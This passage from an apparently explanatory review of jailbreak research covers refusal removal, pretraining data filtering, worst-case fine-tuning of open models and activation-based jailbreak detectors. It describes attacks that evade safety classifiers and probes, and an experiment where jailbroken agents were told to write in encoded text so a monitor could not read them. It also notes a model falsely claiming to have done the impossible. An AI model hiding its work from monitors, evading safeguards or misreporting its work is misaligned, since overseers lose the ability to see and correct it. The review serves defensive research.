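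An older study, *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), compared the quality of harmful answers from the two kinds of model. Chat models retrained to comply gave clearer and more detailed answers than their base models gave to plain requests, so the attacker still benefited from post-training. Attacks on the weights don't always preserve that benefit. Halloran's models mostly kept their ability to follow exact instructions after abliteration but often lost it after training on harmful examples.

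Longer tasks depend even more on what post-training teaches, and jailbreaks may reduce performance on them more. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 act as a research agent on open-ended biology tasks, searching the web and delegating work to copies of itself. It scored 58.6 per cent without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40 per cent of that score under nine jailbreaks, compared with 8 to 15 per cent on the multiple-choice benchmarks. The loss ranged from 1.7 per cent for a simple letter substitution to 75.6 per cent for a prompt that embedded the task in a long pattern of examples.

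When a jailbreak used encoded text, the researchers told the agents to keep working in it so that a monitor couldn't read along, but the agents kept reverting to plain text. A better-adapted attack might reduce performance less. But this version of Opus rarely refused requests even without a jailbreak, so nearly all of the performance loss must have come from the extra work the prompts imposed.

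## What the findings mean for threat models and defences

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, what they can do to it and what they would gain. For a chat model, the gain depends on how the model behaves once jailbroken. If a jailbreak brought back the base model, the attacker would get a model that knows a lot but is awkward to use, and a developer who had tested the base model would have tested the worst case. If a jailbreak removes only the refusals, the attacker gets a capable assistant, and the developer has to assume that it keeps every skill it learned in post-training.

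The persona account adds the worry that a jailbreak produces a character who does harm nobody asked for. It also suggests a defence, activation capping, which can keep a model close to its assistant persona. Impairment would help defenders most, because an attack that damages the model also makes its answers worse. But Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest Claude models lost little ability under most of the attacks they tried. They advise developers not to count on such a loss in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

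Other defences also have gaps. Teaching a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer blocks many attacks that force the opening of its answer, but it doesn't stop an attacker who retrains the model. Repairing a jailbroken model helps only if the developer controls the copy. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data is more appealing, because neither a base model nor an assistant without refusals can output facts it never learned.

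### Keeping knowledge out of the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on ordinary data and the others on data with most of the text related to biological threats removed. To find that text, they had a language model list technical terms from relevant papers, then flagged every document containing at least two of them. In the main phase of training, they dropped all flagged documents, 8.42 per cent of the total. In the final phase, a weaker version of the filter used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training computation.

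O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, so the researchers discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the models couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss of general ability.

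The more important test was whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, and the models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its own activations on a dangerous subject. It quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the same training had no effect on the filtered models. A filtered model has little hidden knowledge to recover, whereas circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the network and blocks access to it, much as Jain and colleagues' "wrapper" hid a counting skill.

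The filter failed when the prompt supplied the facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, filtered models answered well and models with circuit breaking did not, so the two defences complement each other. But an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text defeated every combination of defences. They point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need a model to read it. That is fair for a single fact, but less convincing when a model can search hundreds of papers and combine what they say, which is the kind of skill that post-training develops.

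These models also had no formal instruction training, so the experiment doesn't include a jailbroken chat model. The unfiltered model had fairly limited knowledge because the researchers stopped once it reached 50 per cent on the original test. A much stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from related ones.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content, a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge, out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents because models can learn from stray passages. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from snippets in English web pages. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents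 removed, the figure was about 1/30. By this measure, both methods worked better on larger models.

After chat training, the token-filtered models were about a tenth as likely as an unfiltered model to answer medical questions correctly, so ordinary post-training didn't bring the knowledge back. Rathi and Radford also found that the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones did. This differs from earlier studies of toxic language, which had found something similar to what might be expected here, that a model that knows no medicine would have trouble learning these refusals.

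Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question how much of the resistance to retraining comes from missing knowledge. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models in an equivalent form, which leaves every output unchanged but alters how fast the model learns. After a few hundred training updates, the rewritten filtered model scored about 69 per cent on the questions used for training, matching the unfiltered one. They conclude that filtering may give little or no protection against retraining.

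Their numbers don't fully support that. On questions held back from training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0 per cent and the unfiltered one 60.0. The original filtered model had scored 45.3, so rewriting the weights closed more than half of the gap. With three runs per model and a spread of several points, the remaining gap could be noise. The attacks were also much shorter than those of O'Brien and colleagues, and used test questions for training instead of scientific text. Still, a developer can no longer infer from slow retraining alone that the knowledge is hard to restore. *DETER* (2026) likewise adjusts the strength of its attacks before comparing defences. It also examines whether developers could use the excluded text to make a model harder to retrain, instead of discarding it.

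*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another alternative, which is to confine the dangerous knowledge to part of the network and then remove that part. A developer could still keep a complete version for trusted users. The paper reports tests only on very small models, and according to the paper, the method would probably share filtering's weakness to facts supplied in the prompt.

### A hacking ability that grew after pretraining

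Facts about biology are relatively easy to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge, but hacking skill seems harder, judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the training data so that the public release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model still solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without removing that material and 33.3 per cent for the previous model, Kimi K3.

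The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model could still do most of what the uncut one could. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open Chinese model, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so an attacker put off by the cuts could have used that model instead.

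According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is a version of K3 post-trained with much more computation, so this wasn't pretraining filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' sense. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot traced the hacking ability to two sources: security content in the mid-training data (mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training) and security tasks in the reward training. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks. Whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining presumably stayed.

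Most of the rise from 33.3 to 81 per cent must therefore have come from training that wasn't about security. Writing an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, forming and testing a guess about it, and trying again, and a model that gets better at ordinary programming gets better at all of these. Removing the security material can't remove these skills without also making the model worse at programming.

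A developer who relied on the reversion account and tested only K3's pretrained model would have learned little about the risk from K3.1 Pro, because so much of the ability arrived later. Refusals also matter less than they seem to. The British and American government testing institutes evaluated K3 before K3.1 Pro came out. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped to develop exploits without refusing, so an attacker wouldn't have needed a jailbreak.

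Moonshot's comparison would be more useful if it included how much work it takes to undo the cuts. The missing 9.5 points are a real obstacle if restoring them takes months of expert work, but not if a week of retraining on public security exercises is enough.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

Developers have often judged the danger of an open model by how reliably it refuses harmful requests. This doesn't measure how dangerous the model would be after an attacker removed the refusals. Testing the pretrained model doesn't solve the problem, because it may do badly at long tasks that the finished chat model handles well.

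Many developers therefore test a helpful-only model, like the version of Opus 4.6 that Zhu and colleagues used as a research agent. If the subtraction account is right, such a model is close to what a successful jailbreak produces and may be somewhat stronger, since it doesn't have to work through an encoded prompt.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and could retrain the model extensively but not build one like it from scratch. They first used reward-based training to remove refusals. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and scores on hard science questions held up, as Kabir and Tiganj later found for their own reward-trained models.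 They then trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

Refusals are a poor guide to what a model can do. On one test of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After the retraining, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even with training aimed at that skill.

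In the hacking tests, gpt-oss never refused even before the extra training, which produced at most a slight improvement, within the margin of error. On the hardest exercises, simulated networks that a model has to break into in several steps, every version scored zero unless it received hints. The failures were mostly general ones, such as poor use of time, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. In biology, by contrast, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing the refusals and to better use of a web browser. The attack therefore revealed abilities that refusals had been hiding but gained little otherwise, as subtraction predicts.

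OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained versions didn't reach the company's "High" threshold in biology or hacking. In biology, that threshold means giving novices real help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained model with other open models, reasoning that a release matters less if attackers can already get something similar. The retrained model was generally the best in biology, but not by much. They hadn't retrained the other models in the same way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were.

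A worst-case test is only as good as the attack it uses. A developer who had tested only Kabir and Tiganj's example-trained Llama would have been badly misled about what a better attacker could do. Published weights also stay available, and an attacker a year later will have better data and training methods than the developer had at release. Wallace and colleagues didn't try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, which they mention as a way an attacker might get further.

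Wallace and colleagues tested whether filtering gpt-oss's training data had made any difference. OpenAI had reused an existing filter for dangerous material and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the halving, and compared it with gpt-oss. Gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest, so the halving had no substantial effect. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything on the subject, because a model trained on half as many biology papers can still learn what most of them have in common.

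The persona account points to a gap in all these tests, which measure how well a model performs dangerous tasks on request. They wouldn't detect a model that gives cruel advice to someone with an ordinary problem, as the models trained on insecure code did. They might also miss the habit of claiming to have done the impossible, which Kabir and Tiganj found after reward training. A developer who wants to know how an altered model behaves, as well as what it can do, has to ask it harmless questions too.

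### How far one checkpoint's weaknesses generalise

Safety tests usually examine a single finished model, or checkpoint. Chang and colleagues asked how far the results would apply to another model made in the same way. Their 75 base models came from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. Each base model had two safety-trained copies, which differed only in the order of the training examples. All 150 copies had a billion parameters each and answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

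Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of how often a prompt works, which makes two models look less alike than they are. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the measured correlation r by the models' reliabilities, ρ_a and ρ_b, which are the correlations each model would have with itself if the test were repeated:

corrected r = r / √(ρ_a · ρ_b)

If two models had a measured correlation of 0.85 and each had a reliability of 0.9, the corrected correlation would be 0.94. The table shows the corrected correlations and two related measures. A prompt is "reliable" if it gets past a model's refusals at least nine times in ten, and an attack template has a "lead" if it beats another by 10 to 20 percentage points.

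| What differs between the two models | Correlation | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model (%) | Leads reversed on the other model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of safety-training examples | 0.984 | 75.0 | 2.2 |
| Pretraining run, on the same data | 0.811 | 60.9 | 25.3 |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 | 58.7 | 26.6 |

Some of the prompts came from a benchmark that combines 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates. In 67 per cent of pairs, the best template for one model was also the best for its sister copy from the same pretraining run. The figure was only 27 per cent when the second model came from another pretraining run on the same data. Repeating a run from the same random seed made the models barely more alike. They correlated at 0.844, apparently because graphics chips don't always perform calculations in the same order, and small differences grow over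 a long run.

Developers should retest after every new pretraining run, even if neither the data nor the safety training has changed. After a new round of similar post-training on the same base model, the old list of successful attacks is a good starting point for testing. Researchers who rank attacks on one checkpoint should expect about a quarter of moderate leads to reverse on another run. Comparisons of pretraining data are also risky. When Chang and colleagues compared one model from each of two datasets to see which was easier to jailbreak, they got the wrong order 23.4 per cent of the time.

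None of this hinders an attacker much, though. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93.1 per cent as often on a model from another run on the same data. The ranking of prompts changes more than the danger, and an attacker with a dozen good templates can try them all. All the models were small, and the automatic judge missed many refusals. Its average success rate of 52.8 per cent fell to 27.8 per cent after a check against human labels. The difference between sister copies and separate runs also appeared in human labels for four of the models.

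The correlation of 0.984 doesn't support reversion, because the researchers counted any coherent answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Suppose a base model learned Portuguese in a way that safety training in English didn't reach. The chat model might then comply with harmful requests in Portuguese, in a tidy list with a friendly introduction. It would have inherited the weakness from pretraining but learned this way of answering in post-training.

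Researchers could use the same models to properly test whether jailbreaks restore the base model. The 75 base models are public, and Chang and colleagues have released their safety-trained versions. Researchers could give the same jailbreak prompt to a chat model, its own base model, and a base model from another run on the same data. If jailbreaks restore the base model, the chat model's answers should resemble those of its own base model more than those of the other. The chat model's ordinary, harmless answers would be the control, since a chat model may always resemble its own base model a little.

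### Detecting jailbreaks from activations

A developer who runs the model can also monitor its activations and step in when a detector flags a problem. The detector might recognise the style of a jailbreak prompt, the harm in a request, or a change in the model's own state. Only the last kind of detector depends on jailbroken models having a distinctive internal state.

The classifiers that Kadali and Papalexakis trained mainly recognise jailbreak prompts, since they worked in base and abliterated models as well as in chat models. They can therefore be used for detection whichever account of jailbroken models is right. But someone who has removed the refusals from a model's weights can ask a harmful question in plain words, and the classifiers would then have no jailbreak prompt to detect.

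Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifiers as a defence. A classifier at each layer estimated the probability that a prompt was a jailbreak, and the model skipped the layers where that probability was high. On an abliterated Llama 3.1 8B, the method stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts, and the model still answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts normally. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 jailbreak prompts. "Stopped" includes answers that broke down into repetition or nonsense, so the method blocks harm partly by deliberately impairing the model. They don't report a success rate for the same prompts without the defence, so some of the 78 might have failed anyway.

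Most of the 22 prompts that got through used personas or role-play, and often repeated the character instructions throughout. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks and included no automatically optimised attacks. Results would probably be worse on unfamiliar attacks, as they were for Kirch and colleagues' probes.

Six false alarms per 100 harmless prompts is also a high rate when jailbreaks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, then out of 100,000 prompts the method would stop 78 of the 100 jailbreaks and disrupt about 5,990 harmless conversations, or 77 for each attack stopped. A developer could use such an imprecise detector to choose which conversations to review, but hardly to interrupt them automatically.

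A detector for harmful content avoids some of these problems because it can work however a request is phrased, as long as the model still represents the request as harmful. Models often seem to do so, since abliterated and reward-trained Llamas kept rating harmful requests as ones an assistant should refuse. But in Chua and colleagues' experiments, the harmfulness signal persisted when the attack used a persona prompt and not when it hid the request in code, so a detector relying on that signal might catch the first attack and miss the second.

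Looking for a change in the model itself is the most ambitious option, but what to look for depends on which account is right. If attacks change the model's character, the Assistant Axis is a natural choice. It would be of little use against subtraction, where the model loses only its refusals, because the model would still be acting as the assistant. A model that had reverted to its base would often be easy to detect from its output alone, since it would continue documents instead of answering questions. Subtraction is therefore the hardest case for a defender, because the model behaves normally except that it complies with requests it would otherwise refuse.

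Attackers can also adapt to a detector, much as models retrained against a fixed harmfulness probe learned to evade it. Classifiers that read the conversation have a similar weakness. Zhu and colleagues tested an automated attack on the classifiers that protect three Claude models. Using 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack got past the classifiers 92 to 100 per cent of the time. The versions that fooled the classifiers best did not degrade the model's answers more than the other versions did.

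All of these detectors depend on the developer running the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the detector out, so most of an open model's protection has to come from the developer's choices about data and training before release.
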